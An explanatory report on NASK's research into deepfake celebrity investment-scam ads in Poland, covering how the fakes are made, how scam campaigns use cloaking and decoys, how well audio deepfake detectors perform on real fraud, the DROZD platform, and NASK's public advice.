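# NASK's research on deepfakes and its warnings about AI impersonation scams

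## What is NASK, and how do the deepfake scams it studies work?

NASK is Poland's state research institute for cybersecurity and artificial intelligence. Part of its work concerns deepfakes, recordings or images in which AI has made a real person appear to say or do something they did not. Many of the deepfakes it studies come from social media advertisements in which a well-known Pole seems to recommend an investment that does not exist. Staff in NASK's Department of Audiovisual Analysis and Biometric Systems collect these recordings and build software to detect them. Their main project in 2025 was DROZD, a detection platform. NASK's *News from the Department of Audiovisual Analysis and Biometric Systems* (2025) also mentions work on partial deepfakes, which combine real and synthetic passages in one recording, and on the misuse of logos.

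Two other NASK units also deal with these ads. CERT Polska, the incident response team, handles reports of online fraud and keeps the Warning List, a register of dangerous domains that Polish internet providers use to block access. OAD, the Disinformation Analysis Centre, monitors social media and reports content to the platforms. Standerski (2026), a secretary of state at Poland's Digital Affairs Ministry, told parliament in July 2026 that OAD classifies deepfake investment ads as "impersonation", a category that also includes fake accounts and websites. OAD's impersonation figures therefore cover more than deepfakes.

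### What the software changes

People use the word "deepfake" for several operations. *Jak dobrym kłamcą jest AI?* ("How good a liar is AI?"), a 2024 slide talk by Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, Ołowski and colleagues, describes many of them, including putting one person's face on another's head, animating a face with someone else's movements, blending two faces, and generating a face that belongs to nobody. The operation that matters most for the ads is the lip-sync deepfake, in which the scammer takes real footage of a person and uses software to alter only the mouth so that it matches a new soundtrack.

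That soundtrack is usually synthetic too, made in one of two ways. With text-to-speech, the scammer types a script and the software reads it aloud in a copy of the impersonated person's voice. With voice conversion (the slides call it "speech-to-speech"), someone speaks the script and the software changes the recording to sound like another person. Bartuzi-Trokielewicz and colleagues say text-to-speech needs one minute of recorded speech and voice conversion needs seven. Those figures are now out of date. Kushal Pokhrel and colleagues, in ACM's *WWW Companion '26* (2026), the proceedings of a large web research conference, describe a text-to-speech system that runs on a consumer laptop and copies a voice from a clip of five to ten seconds. The difference hardly matters for politicians and television journalists, who already have hours of speech online.

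Altering only the mouth is easier than swapping the whole face. A full face swap has to look convincing in every frame, including those where the head turns or a hand passes in front of the face. A lip-sync deepfake leaves the eyes, hair, gestures and studio as the camera recorded them, so the software can make mistakes only in a small part of the picture. Footage of newsreaders is nearly ideal because they face the camera, sit fairly still, and are already familiar to viewers as a source of information. Scammers can also reuse the same clip to promote a different investment by changing the script and the mouth movements.

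The method leaves one trace because the original footage exists somewhere. NASK's researchers paired 224 manipulated videos with their originals to examine how the manipulation changes the meaning of what a person said and how it affects biometric systems, according to NASK's *A Strong Start to the Year for the Department of Audiovisual Analysis* (2026).

### One fake investment, step by step

CERT Polska's *Ad fraud on large online platforms* (2024) is the fullest public account of the scam from inside NASK, and it uses a fake investment site called "Infinity Bitwave" as its running example.

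The scam starts with a sponsored post, which the buyer can target by age, gender, origin or interests using the platform's ordinary advertising tools. The post imitates a well-known news portal and carries a shocking headline, often with a public figure in it. Some of the pictures show celebrities beaten up or in hospital, while others advertise easy money or insider access to a government investment programme. Facebook's tools also let advertisers display one web address and link to another, so the ad can show the address of gazeta.pl, a real Polish news site, but lead somewhere else.

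A user who clicks arrives at a page about the supposed investment, with a contact form. The form asks for no money, so a curious person might fill it in before deciding whether to invest. A "consultant" then phones and encourages the victim to sign a contract, open an account on the fake platform and transfer money. Later, the caller asks the victim to install software that gives remote access to their phone and computer.

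Victims sometimes lose more than a million złoty, roughly 250,000 euro. They can also lose more than they had. CERT Polska describes people who must repay loans that the criminals took out, and whose stolen identities the criminals then used to deceive others.

The scammers have also prepared for people who check before they pay. Anyone who searched Google for reviews of Infinity Bitwave found fake ones ranked near the top. YouTube had more, including deepfakes that used the faces and voices of well-known Polish entrepreneurs and influencers. One showed Rafał Brzoska, the founder of the parcel-locker company InPost, apparently reviewing the platform. This seems to me the nastiest part of the design, because it catches people who followed the usual advice to look a company up first.

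Deepfakes play a limited part in these scams. They draw people in at the start and reassure them in the middle, but a person on the telephone persuades them to hand over the money. The fraud is also older than the technology. In 2022 CSIRT KNF, the incident response team of Poland's financial supervisor, was already warning about sponsored Facebook posts that used images of Polish footballers to promote fake investments. Synthetic video adds an endorsement in an imitation of the celebrity's voice, where the older ads used a photograph and an invented quotation.

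In 2024 CERT Polska noticed the same techniques in ads for miracle medicines and dietary supplements. These ads seem to show doctors, rather than entrepreneurs, vouching for a product and journalists reporting on it in a news programme. The linked pages mostly imitate news sites such as TVP Info, though some imitate government sites, including the Ministry of Health's. Scammers also exploit current events, such as the floods in Lower Silesia, after which sponsored posts promoted a fake fundraiser in the name of the Great Orchestra of Christmas Charity, one of Poland's best-known charities.

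### How the ads stay out of sight

The scammers use cloaking to get their ads past the platform's reviewers. They show reviewers a harmless page or ad and show everyone else the fraudulent one.

The website uses cloaking to screen visitors. Its server checks technical details of each visit for signs of an analyst or an automated checker, and it turns away known network addresses of NASK, the financial supervisor, Facebook and Google. In CERT Polska's example, the same ad led a visitor who looked like a bot to a static page, supposedly from a team of business coaches, and led a visitor with a more typical browser and address to the scam.

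Scammers use a similar trick with the ad itself by publishing it in several versions. In Standerski's examples, the main version may show a sunset or an item of clothing, while users see the version with the fake endorsement. Meta's Ad Library, a public archive of advertising on Facebook and Instagram, often holds only the harmless version, so outsiders can't rely on it to check the ad. Scammers also pad images and videos with unrelated material, which makes the scam version harder to find.

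The archive has delays even when scammers use no tricks. CERT Polska measured delays of up to 24 hours in 2024, and Standerski reported up to 72 hours in 2026. CERT Polska compared its figure with phishing statistics, which show that more than half of victims hand over their data within the first hour and that the average campaign lasts 21 hours from first victim to last. The comparison is loose because an investment scam takes longer to empty an account, but the scammer needs only a telephone number to begin. Google's ad archive has no keyword search, so an analyst must already know the advertiser's name.

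None of this requires much skill, because scammers can use ready-made commercial ad-tracking software, which advertisers normally use to route and measure clicks. The security firms Infoblox and Confiant spent four months tracing criminal use of this software and identified about 15,500 domains that delivered cloaked AI investment scams, according to TechRadar's *A foundational block of modern cybercrime*.

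### Campaigns built from a few templates

NASK's researchers have also studied whole campaigns, since any single ad may be a decoy. In February 2026, NASK announced that Ewelina Bartuzi-Trokielewicz and Alicja Martinek would present at the ACM Web Conference their long-term analyses of fraudulent advertising, which covered thousands of ads and hundreds of campaigns. They had reconstructed how the campaigns grow, mask themselves and rotate their resources.

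The ACM Web Conference's *Accepted Papers* (2026) lists Mateusz Trokielewicz of Warsaw University of Technology as a third author on the resulting workshop paper, *Deception Factories*. The programme of the ACM Web Conference (2026) also includes *Anatomy of Generative Scam Campaigns in Online Advertising Ecosystems* without naming its authors, and NASK's announcement gives no titles, so the phrase "thousands of ads" may describe either paper or both.

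*Deception Factories* examines a large collection of real fraud and disinformation campaigns, ranging from small to industrial in scale, that were built around AI-generated or manipulated media. It finds that the large campaigns grow by producing superficial variants of a few templates rather than inventing new stories. They also systematically use cloaking, surrounding a fairly stable core of fraudulent content with a much larger volume of auxiliary and decoy content. Decoys account for most of a campaign's growth.

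Suppose, for example, that a campaign consists of one lip-sync video in twenty slightly different versions, plus four hundred pictures of sunsets. It could be counted as 420 ads, twenty fraudulent items or one distinct deepfake. A deepfake detector that examined every file would correctly pass the sunsets, even though they are also part of the scam. If a platform deleted one version of the video, the scammer would still have nineteen. The authors therefore argue for defences that target the behaviour of campaigns rather than individual files.

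Limited evidence from outside NASK fits this picture. In *Global Scam Machines* (2026), the security firm Bitdefender analysed 310 scam campaigns on Meta's platforms between 9 February and 5 March 2026 and found them in at least 25 countries. The campaigns shared features with the scams NASK studies, including trusted news brands, real personalities and evasion techniques. In *26,000 scam ads slip through Meta, hijacking Aussie CEOs and media identities*, Mathur (2026) puts the number of ads at more than 26,000, or about 84 per campaign on average. That average does not separate decoys from fraudulent ads, but it does suggest heavy reuse.

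KommAustria, Austria's communications regulator, found in its *Analysis of the online advertising fraud ecosystem on Meta platforms* that Meta had already removed 62.4% of the identified ads by the time the researchers collected their data. The ads tended to run for only a few days or even hours, and new ones kept appearing. A scam can thrive despite a high removal rate because replacing an ad with another variant of the same template costs very little.

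### How many there are

Nobody has a reliable count for Poland. In a reply to parliament, Standerski estimated that "core" scam items using synthetic or manipulated content could exceed 160,000 a year, or about 440 a day. "Core" presumably means the items that carry the fraud, excluding the decoys, as distinguished in *Deception Factories*. Standerski calls the estimate indicative, and it assumes that scammers would be as active all year as in their busiest periods. It is therefore better read as a rate they have reached at times than as a yearly total. It also covers all synthetic and manipulated content, including ads that impersonate no particular person.

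Recorded crime figures are firmer, but they cover computer fraud of all kinds. Poland's reporting systems registered 97,995 incidents of computer fraud in 2024 and 253,238 in 2025, more than two and a half times as many. The ministry keeps no separate statistics on deepfake fraud, so these totals include many scams with no synthetic media and don't show how much of the rise is due to deepfakes. They also can't be combined with the earlier figures, which count pieces of content rather than incidents, because a single video may deceive hundreds of people or none.

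Counts from different years are hard to compare because analysts may have filed earlier deepfake cases under phishing, false investment advertising or impersonation, and the ministry's classification is still changing. Standerski also reports a slight recent fall in the number of items detected, but warns that scammers' activity may not have fallen as much. Some campaigns now show users ads that never appear in the same form in the public archives, so analysts cannot count them.

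## How well do deepfake detectors work on real scams?

Academic deepfake detectors score well on standard test datasets but much worse on recordings from real scams. NASK's main evidence is *Audio Deepfake Detectors vs. Real Fraud* (Gajewska, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, 2026), which tested five detectors on speech from fraudulent ads. Testing sound rather than pictures makes sense for lip-sync deepfakes, because most of the forgery is in the soundtrack.

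### From a recording to a verdict

An audio detector usually has two parts. The front end converts the sound into numbers that describe it, and the classifier converts those numbers into a score for how likely the speech is to be synthetic.

Gajewska and colleagues first converted every recording to mono at 16,000 samples per second and cut it into non-overlapping five-second clips. They trimmed long silences from the start and end but kept the pauses within speech, because odd timing can reveal a synthetic voice. Each full clip consists of 80,000 numbers, which most detectors summarise before classifying the clip.

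Traditionally, the software summarizes a clip as cepstral coefficients. It divides the clip into frames of a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy in different frequency bands, and condenses the result into a short list of numbers for each frame. One version, MFCC, spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does, with more of them at low frequencies. Another, LFCC, spaces them evenly, which keeps more detail at high frequencies, where listeners notice little but synthesis software can leave traces.

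Wav2Vec 2.0 is a newer front end, a neural network that Facebook's researchers trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech by hiding stretches and having it identify what was missing. Its output describes speech in more detail than a fixed formula does. Four of the five models in the NASK study (MesoNet, LCNN, SpecRNet and AASIST) are classifiers that need a front end. The fifth, RawNet3, learns its own features from the raw waveform.

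Each clip gets its own score, so the software also needs a rule for combining the scores into one verdict. The simplest rule is to average them.

### What an equal error rate means

Researchers often summarise a detector's performance as its equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags genuine recordings. Suppose, for example, that a detector gives ten fakes and ten genuine recordings a score from 0 to 100, and that its user flags everything above a chosen threshold:

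| Threshold | Fakes missed | Genuine recordings flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 80 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The two kinds of error match at a threshold of 50, so the equal error rate is 10%. Guessing would give 50%.

A detector with a low error rate can still raise many false alarms. If a platform scanned a million videos, a thousand of them fake, a detector with an equal error rate of 5% would catch 950 fakes and wrongly flag 49,950 genuine videos. Fewer than one in fifty of the flagged videos would be fake.

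The equal error rate also overstates how well a detector would work in practice, because researchers choose the threshold after the test, when they know which recordings are fake. Anyone checking new ads has to set it beforehand. Suppose recordings from social media all score 30 points lower than those in the table, perhaps because compression has blurred the traces. The detector still separates fakes from genuine recordings as well as before, so its equal error rate is still 10%. But with the threshold left at 50, it now misses half the fakes, as it did earlier with a threshold of 80.

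### A test set made of fraud

Gajewska and colleagues started with 9,146 web addresses from online fraud campaigns. Most led to images, and 1,677 led to videos. From these they extracted a little over 600 unique samples with manipulated speech. The drop is unsurprising because the campaigns reuse their templates heavily.

The Incident-Based Dataset contains 352 verified scam videos and 590 genuine clips, covering 327 people. It has 12.5 hours of synthetic speech, or just over two minutes per scam video on average, and 19.3 hours of genuine speech. A separate set contains 34 partial deepfakes.

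The researchers cut the main dataset into clips and used 16,043 for training and 3,254 for testing. They made sure that nobody's voice appeared in both groups, because otherwise a detector could do well by memorising voices. If most training clips of one entrepreneur were fake, for instance, it might learn to flag that entrepreneur's voice even in genuine interviews.

The speaker split doesn't rule out every shortcut. Scammers who impersonate different people may use the same voice software, background music or script, and these could appear in both the training and test data. A detector might then do better on the test than it would on new scams.

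### The fall, and two attempts to repair it

The five detectors, trained on standard research datasets, performed poorly on the scam recordings. Koźbiał (2026) reports in *Polish Research on Biometrics and Deepfakes at WACV 2026* that Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, presenting NASK's work, also said that detectors do well on reference datasets but often fail on real incidents.

Sound quality is one possible explanation. Scam recordings have usually gone through editing software and a platform's compression, while research recordings tend to be cleaner. To test this, Gajewska and colleagues added noise, compression and other distortions to the training data, but the detectors improved only modestly. Poor sound therefore seems to explain only part of the failure, although the artificial distortions may not closely match real ones.

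Detection improved significantly when the researchers added recordings of real scams to the training data. These recordings reflect the voices, software and editing habits that scammers currently use, so researchers don't have to guess what those are.

*Fake Speech Wild*, a Chinese study, found a similar pattern. It tested detectors on real and fake speech from social media, and those trained on public datasets did poorly. Distorting the training data made them more robust. When the researchers also trained them on some of the social media recordings, the average equal error rate fell to 3.54% across all the test sets, which included several older public ones.

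Such a repair may not last. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize* (2025) argues that adding a few more datasets cannot solve the problem. Speech recognition systems can apply what they learn in one setting to another because human speech has a common structure. A deepfake detector depends on small differences between real and synthetic audio, which vary with the synthesis software, the language and the recording conditions. Attackers can also look for the combination a detector handles worst, so its average performance is a poor measure of its security.

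I don't think this contradicts the NASK result, but it limits what one can expect from it. Retraining a detector on last month's scams should help while scammers keep using the same tools, but it will need retraining again when they change tools. NASK is well placed to do this because its staff keep collecting new ads. Repeated retraining can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network gets worse at old tasks as it learns new ones. NASK lists this among Gajewska's research topics.

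### When only part of a recording is fake

Partial deepfakes make the rule for combining clip scores much more important. Suppose a two-minute recording is split into 24 clips, three of them synthetic, and the detector correctly gives each synthetic clip a score of 90 and each genuine clip a score of 10. The average would be 20, below a threshold of 50, so the recording would pass as genuine.

Flagging a recording whenever any single clip scores above the threshold would catch this one, but it would also produce many more false alarms. If each genuine clip had a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors were independent, a genuine recording of 24 clips would have a 71% chance of being flagged. Errors within one recording tend to occur together, so the true figure would probably be lower, but still far above 5%. Intermediate rules, such as averaging only the few highest scores, would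 produce fewer false alarms but could miss more fakes.

Gajewska and colleagues compared several ways of combining the scores for partial deepfakes. They had only 34 such recordings, so the comparison is rough, with each recording accounting for about three percentage points of the result. Cutting the audio every five seconds adds a complication, because a join between genuine and fake audio can fall inside a clip.

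### How other detectors compare

Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, measured this failure with five detectors and two collections of social media audio. They set the detectors' thresholds before the test, as a real user would have to. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of flagged recordings that are fake with the share of fakes that the detector flags.

On In-the-Wild, a 2022 collection of celebrity recordings that the NASK study also used, the F1 score was 91.35% with a threshold chosen after the fact but as low as 64.65% with one chosen beforehand, so much of the error came from the threshold. On the newer SocialDF collection, the detectors could barely tell real recordings from fake ones. Their F1 score was 52.92% even with a threshold chosen after the fact, and 50.89% with one chosen beforehand. A program that called every recording fake would score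 67% on a collection that was half fake.

All this evidence concerns models from academic research. Commercial detectors do much better, at least on a benchmark run by Podonos, which keeps the correct answers private so that vendors can't train on them. In Podonos' *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, open models including LCNN and AASIST, both in the NASK study, were 48% to 63% accurate. The two best commercial products scored above 96%.

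The commercial products vary widely in accuracy, however. According to Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top-tier audio deepfake detection accuracy in new benchmark*, Resemble AI's detector missed 1.4% of fakes and flagged 2.5% of genuine recordings as fake. Hive's detector was 83.5% accurate. Reality Defender's was 71.3% accurate and flagged more than half of the genuine recordings as fake.

Podonos later tested newer open models to see whether old training data explained the weak scores. The newer models did not generalise well either, according to its *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*. Meanwhile, the best commercial products have kept improving. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026), a paper from the company that led the ranking in November 2026, reports an equal error rate of 0.14% for the company's main model on ASVspoof 5, a standard research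 test.

So the NASK study doesn't show that no software can recognise a cloned voice. But Podonos did not build its benchmark from scam ads, and detectors that score well on one collection have repeatedly failed to do so on another. The useful experiment would be to run the leading commercial products on NASK's 352 scam videos.

Detectors that examine pictures also have trouble outside the laboratory. *Fit for Purpose* tested them on political deepfakes that had circulated since 2018. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. Guessing would give 50%, and no academic or government detector reached 75%. Paid tools were better at separating fakes from genuine items but often missed many fakes at their default settings. Most detectors did worse on video than on still images.

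NASK's researchers have also tried to detect fake ads from their words alone. In *Detecting deepfakes and false ads through analysis of text and social engineering*, Martinek and Bartuzi-Trokielewicz analyse an ad's transcript for stylistic inconsistencies, grammatical mistakes and common manipulation techniques. This can still work if a scammer switches to better voice software but keeps the same sales pitch. The grammatical clues will probably become less useful, though, since current language models write fluent Polish.

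### Faces, voices and their originals

Biometric systems do a different job from deepfake detectors. Speaker verification, for instance, checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker. A good clone may pass because it is made to sound like that person, so a bank that uses voice checks also needs to test for synthetic speech.

The way someone speaks may affect how easily such a check can be fooled. Gajewska and Martinek presented a paper in Rotterdam in 2025 on speech fluency and the vulnerability of voice verification systems. NASK's speech dataset, described in *Read and Tell* (Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, Martinek, Gajewska and colleagues, 2026), helps with the same question because it includes both scripted and spontaneous speech. Having both also matters for detectors, because text-to-speech software reads from a script, while much genuine footage of public figures comes from interviews.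 A detector trained only on fluent fakes and hesitant genuine speech might learn to recognise reading aloud, and then flag a real newsreader.

NASK's researchers paired 224 manipulated videos with their originals. *Faces of Deception* (Bartuzi-Trokielewicz, Roszczewska and Martinek, 2026), a study of lip-sync ads with politicians, appears to use these pairs. A common problem in this kind of research is that a fake video of a politician and an unrelated genuine one may differ in lighting, camera angle and sound, any of which could change a face recognition score. Comparing the fake with its original solves this, because nearly all of the difference comes from the manipulation or from later compression. Researchers can also compare the two transcripts to see exactly how the scammer changed the politician's message.

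Face recognition scores vary considerably even for unmanipulated images and videos, and NASK's VIBEFACE dataset shows by how much. It contains 2,250 images and 1,550 videos of 50 people, balanced by gender, age and ethnic group, in different lighting and with and without glasses. In one video scenario NASK describes, the widely used ArcFace model scored 0.836 in artificial light without glasses and 0.707 in the same light with them. The averages for women and men in that scenario were nearly the same, at 0.805 and 0.809. A small drop in a suspicious video's score could therefore have an innocent cause.

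### DROZD

DROZD, a web platform, is NASK's attempt to turn this research into something people can use. The name stands for "Detection and Recognition of Deepfakes". NASK describes the platform as multimodal, meaning it works with more than one kind of data, such as sound and pictures.

NASK's *Showcasing DROZD at IJCB 2025 in Osaka* (2025) describes two versions of DROZD. The public version classifies content, and the expert version also explains its decision. An analyst needs that explanation to check the decision. From a score of 87 alone, for example, an analyst can't tell whether the software reacted to the voice, the mouth or a noisy recording.

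NASK's developers concentrated on lip-sync deepfakes, whereas many research projects focus on fully computer-generated content. They also optimised DROZD for deepfakes of people with high public influence. Both choices suit the scam ads, which use altered footage of a fairly small group of well-known Poles, but they probably make DROZD perform worse on other material, such as an ad for a miracle medicine in which the "doctor" is an unknown or invented person.

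DROZD's modular design makes it easier for its developers to connect it to outside platforms. In principle, they can also replace a component that no longer catches newer scams without rebuilding the rest, which would be useful if voice detectors need regular retraining. NASK also designed DROZD to run with limited computing resources, which restricts the size of its models but makes it cheaper to check many ads.

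In December 2025 NASK said the project was entering its final phase. In September 2026 it listed DROZD among the technologies it would show at its Transfer Technology Day in Warsaw, a conference about bringing research into commercial and public use. NASK says DROZD is highly accurate, but its announcements include no accuracy figure for either laboratory recordings or real scam ads.

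## What does NASK tell the public, and does the advice hold up?

Few people run a detector on an ad before clicking it, so NASK also tries to teach viewers to recognise scams. Some of its advice concerns flaws in the recording, such as a blurred mouth, and the rest concerns the message, such as a promise of easy money. Recent studies suggest that visible and audible flaws are becoming a poor way to spot a fake, while a promise of easy money is as suspicious as ever, even when the fake is convincing.

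### Warnings from 2024 to 2026

NASK warned in May 2024 that deepfake scams had multiplied since the start of the month. According to Polskie Radio's *Growing threat of deepfake scams involving prominent figures* (2024), the videos showed President Andrzej Duda, Health Minister Izabela Leszczyna, the footballer Robert Lewandowski, Rafał Brzoska and the influencer Kamil Labudda, known as Budda. All of them seemed to recommend "exceptionally profitable" investments, often in the layout of a television news programme. NASK also said text-to-speech now needed only a few seconds of someone's speech and voice conversion about a minute, far less than the amounts given in its researchers' 2024 slide talk.

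In July NASK published *Lista osób, których wizerunek przestępcy wykorzystali w oszustwach deepfake* (2024), a list of people whom criminals had impersonated in deepfake scams. It has 121 entries, one of which names two people, and covers scams aimed at Polish users on Facebook, TikTok, X and YouTube from the start of the year to 12 July. Experts in NASK's AI division compiled it with two other NASK teams and CSIRT KNF.

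Journalists are the largest group on the list, with 39 entries, followed by 26 politicians, 13 businesspeople and nine members of the clergy. Actors, athletes, singers and influencers have six entries each, doctors have five, and the remaining five are classed as "other". The classification is loose, since Kate Middleton is listed as a politician. Other foreigners on the list include Ursula von der Leyen, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Simon Leviev, the swindler from a Netflix documentary.

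Polskie Radio's *Polish research institute warns against deepfake videos featuring celebrities* (2024) reported in August that journalists made up 32% of verified cases and politicians 21%. Both groups make up the same shares of the list, so the percentages probably count people rather than ads. If so, a newsreader who appeared in one ad counts as much as an entrepreneur who appeared in a thousand.

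Scammers went on to impersonate other public figures. *Masz wpływ* ("You have influence"), a NASK guide for online creators (Adamczyk, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz et al., 2026), describes ads with the former First Lady Jolanta Kwaśniewska as one of Poland's most widespread campaigns of late 2025. In August 2026 Brzoska, by then a vocal critic of Meta, drew attention to a deepfake of President Karol Nawrocki promising huge profits, according to Wprost's *Brzoska pokazał „fałszywego Nawrockiego”* (2026).

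A month later, Bartuzi-Trokielewicz told a conference that NASK had found 16,000 AI-generated ads in five weeks of monitoring. According to WirtualneMedia.pl's *NASK* (2026), the ads used the images of more than 450 people, which is about 35 ads per person. That is about four times as many people as in 2024, but NASK may simply have searched more thoroughly. The new count is about 457 ads a day, close to the 440 a day in Standerski's estimate of "core" scam items. Both figures may come from the same monitoring, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

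Bartuzi-Trokielewicz also put Poles' losses to fraudulent ads at about 537 million złoty. Neither WirtualneMedia.pl nor netTG.pl's *Nie daj się! Polacy na oszukańczych reklamach stracili około 537 mln zł*, which carried the Polish Press Agency's report, gives the period this estimate covers or the method behind it. The estimate seems to cover all fraudulent ads, including those made without AI.

Two warnings in November 2026 were about disinformation rather than fraud. On 10 November NASK (2026) warned that people were using AI tools to "edit" photos and video stills after tragic events in Kraków and Ostrowiec Świętokrzyski. The tools added details that were not in the originals, so people who only wanted a clearer picture could spread false information by accident.

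On 20 November, after objects fell on Polish territory during a Russian attack on Ukraine, NASK exposed a fake image of Polish F-16 fighter jets chasing a missile and reported it to the platforms. OAD was also examining claims that Ukraine had staged the incident and conspiracy theories about a plan to call off elections, according to Geekweek Interia's *Deepfake z polskimi F-16*. NASK called the image a deepfake although the image impersonated nobody, which is a broader use of the word than in its work on scam ads.

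### What to look and listen for

TVP World reported four technical signs of a deepfake from NASK's May 2024 warning: distortion around the mouth, unnatural head movements or expressions, wrong word endings and odd intonation. The two visual signs make sense for lip-sync deepfakes, which alter only the mouth, so a nod or raised eyebrow from the original footage may fall on the wrong word.

Alicja Martinek of NASK told Polish radio that one of the easiest ways to spot a deepfake is to check whether the lips match the speech. She said viewers can no longer blame a mismatch on a slow internet connection. Other signs she mentioned were mechanical speech, wrong pronouns, and trouble with dates, numbers and gender.

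A synthetic voice has many chances to make such mistakes in Polish, because nouns, adjectives and numbers change their endings according to their role in the sentence. Scripts often contain digits, and the voice software has to work out the right ending. "Five" on its own is *pięć*, but "up to 5 people" is read as *do pięciu osób*. If the software reads the 5 in that phrase as *pięć*, a Polish listener will hear the mistake at once.

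Past-tense verbs also show the speaker's gender. A man says *zarobiłem* for "I earned" and a woman says *zarobiłam*. A scammer who reuses a man's script for a woman, or translates one carelessly from English, can get the gender wrong. Better translation would fix the verbs, but the voice software will keep misreading numbers until it improves or scammers write them out in words.

Scammers also add noise and spots to their videos to hide traces of AI and confuse detection software, according to TVP World. The noise can mask a slight blur around the mouth, and viewers may blame any remaining flaws on a bad recording.

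NASK also warns about messages that promise quick profits, make exclusive offers, appeal to emotion or press people to act fast. Martinek said that viewers don't need technical tools to see that something is wrong with a miracle cure or an investment that sounds too good to be true. In a slide presentation, NASK (2024) advised people who get a suspicious call to hang up and ring the person the caller claims to be, rather than take the caller's word for it.

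NASK also wants people to report what they find. Its current instructions, from a 2026 handbook for older people, depend on what has happened:

| What has happened | Where to report it |
|---|---|
| An email or deepfake tries to obtain money or data | CERT Polska, through its website or the government's mObywatel app |
| A text message contains a suspicious link | Forward it free of charge to 8080 |
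| A post spreads false or manipulated information | OAD |
| A recording may be a deepfake | NASK's email address for deepfakes, where staff can check it |
| Someone has lost money or banking details | The police and the bank |

In 2024 NASK said that it also used recordings from the deepfake address in its research on automatic detection.

### Lessons for older people and online creators

The handbook is *#Halo! Tu cyberbezpieczny Senior! Nie zadzierAI ze mną* (Frankiewicz and Adamczyk, 2026), whose title works "AI" into the Polish for "don't mess with me". It teaches mostly through examples. One is a fake photograph of European leaders waiting humbly outside the Oval Office, in which some of them have the wrong number of legs. Another is the case of a Frenchwoman who sent about 800,000 euros to a fraudster posing as Brad Pitt.

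To avoid investment scams, the handbook advises readers not to trust social media ads in which celebrities promise quick profits. It also explains how scammers use sentimental AI pictures, such as one of a lonely old woman with a birthday cake. Once a post has attracted enough likes, the scammer can edit it to add a link to a fake charity collection. Frankiewicz and Adamczyk also ask readers not to mock victims, who often feel ashamed. Victims who expect ridicule may not report their losses.

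The handbook is part of a larger campaign that NASK runs with Poland's cybercrime police and the Warsaw Institute of Banking. Standerski says the campaign's leaflets, posters and articles cover subjects including phishing, telephone fraud and safe online banking. The campaign has covered deepfakes since at least 2024, when *#Halo! Tu cyberbezpieczny Senior* (Frankiewicz, Grabowska et al., 2024) included a chapter on deepfakes and fake investments.

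*Masz wpływ*, the creators' guide from May 2026, has a longer list of signs. Audio signs include an even pace, missing breaths and a metallic echo, while visual signs include overly smooth skin and inconsistent lighting. The guide also advises readers to ask whether the scene makes sense and whether the words suit the speaker. It warns that no single sign proves a recording is fake, but that several together are a reason to check it.

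The guide also lists detection tools, including Resemble AI's and Hive's but not DROZD, and tells readers to treat their results as hints. That caution is sensible because Resemble AI's and Hive's tools performed very differently in the Podonos benchmark.

Adamczyk and colleagues also advise creators whom scammers impersonate to save screenshots, links and dates, report the material to the platform and CERT Polska, consider legal action, and quickly tell their followers what is fake. If the platform doesn't react, they recommend reporting again, from several accounts if possible. Małgorzata Rozenek-Majdan, a television personality on NASK's 2024 list, says in the guide that she warned her followers at once when ads showed her promoting a money-making app.

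The guide also recommends "prebunking", which means explaining a trick before people encounter it. A creator could, for instance, keep an official page that lists all their accounts and explains how they work with sponsors. Followers who later saw a surprising endorsement would know where to check it.

### Can people still spot a fake?

Looking for flaws works much less well on the newest videos. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips and asked which were fake. Participants recognised only 52.6% of the fakes in the new collection, which came from seven recent AI video generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes in two other collections. They correctly identified 76.0% of the new collection's genuine videos.

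Participants did better than the paper suggests when it describes their 52.6% detection rate for the new fakes as barely above chance. They called only 24% of the genuine videos fake, less than half that rate. Detection also varied widely. Participants caught 76.5% of the videos from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those LTX 2.3 made by animating a still from a real video. They suspected genuine videos at about the same rate, so looking for flaws was essentially useless against these LTX 2.3 fakes.

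Most of the scam ads NASK studies alter real footage instead of generating a whole scene. The closest match in the study is the fakes made with two lip-sync programs, Diff2Lip and LatentSync, in one of the other collections. Participants caught 82.6% of the Diff2Lip fakes but only 45.3% of the LatentSync ones, and they wrongly suspected 27.2% of the genuine videos in that collection. A blurred or badly timed mouth can still reveal a scam, but the absence of these flaws is not evidence that a video is real.

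The clips had no sound, so participants couldn't check whether the lips matched the speech or listen for grammatical mistakes, and they had no sales pitch to judge. With these clues, people might do better on real ads. But the participants knew that some clips were fake and could watch each one up to ten times, whereas someone scrolling through Facebook is probably not looking for fakes.

Voices seem no easier to judge. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of recordings that they thought were synthetic. The listeners did worse than chance at detecting fully synthetic speech. Yet they rated real and synthetic speech differently on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the voice sounded, so they apparently noticed a difference without concluding that the speech was fake. Changing the instructions had no overall effect on their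 accuracy, which is discouraging for campaigns that tell people to listen for a mechanical voice.

The rule in the seniors' handbook avoids the problem because people can follow it without deciding whether a video is fake. Someone who ignores every social media ad in which a celebrity promises quick profits will avoid both perfect and clumsy deepfakes, as well as bad investments that real celebrities recommend. They will miss very few sound investments, since few are sold that way.

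Checking the source should also keep working as fakes improve, but people need to know how to do it. Scammers imitate news sites and plant fake reviews, so searching for the investment's name can lead back to the scam. It is safer to go to a source that the ad didn't supply, such as the celebrity's official page or the financial supervisor. Source checks matter even more for cases like the F-16 image, which had no sales pitch or voice to examine. Viewers could best protect themselves by waiting for confirmation from the armed forces or an established news outlet.

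Neither study tested these rules, so the case for them rests on reasoning. There is also little public evidence on NASK's campaigns. Standerski reports that a NASK pilot programme in which pupils taught older people digital skills, including how to recognise online threats, reached 10,349 seniors in 2024 and 2025. That figure measures attendance and doesn't show whether the participants became harder to deceive.

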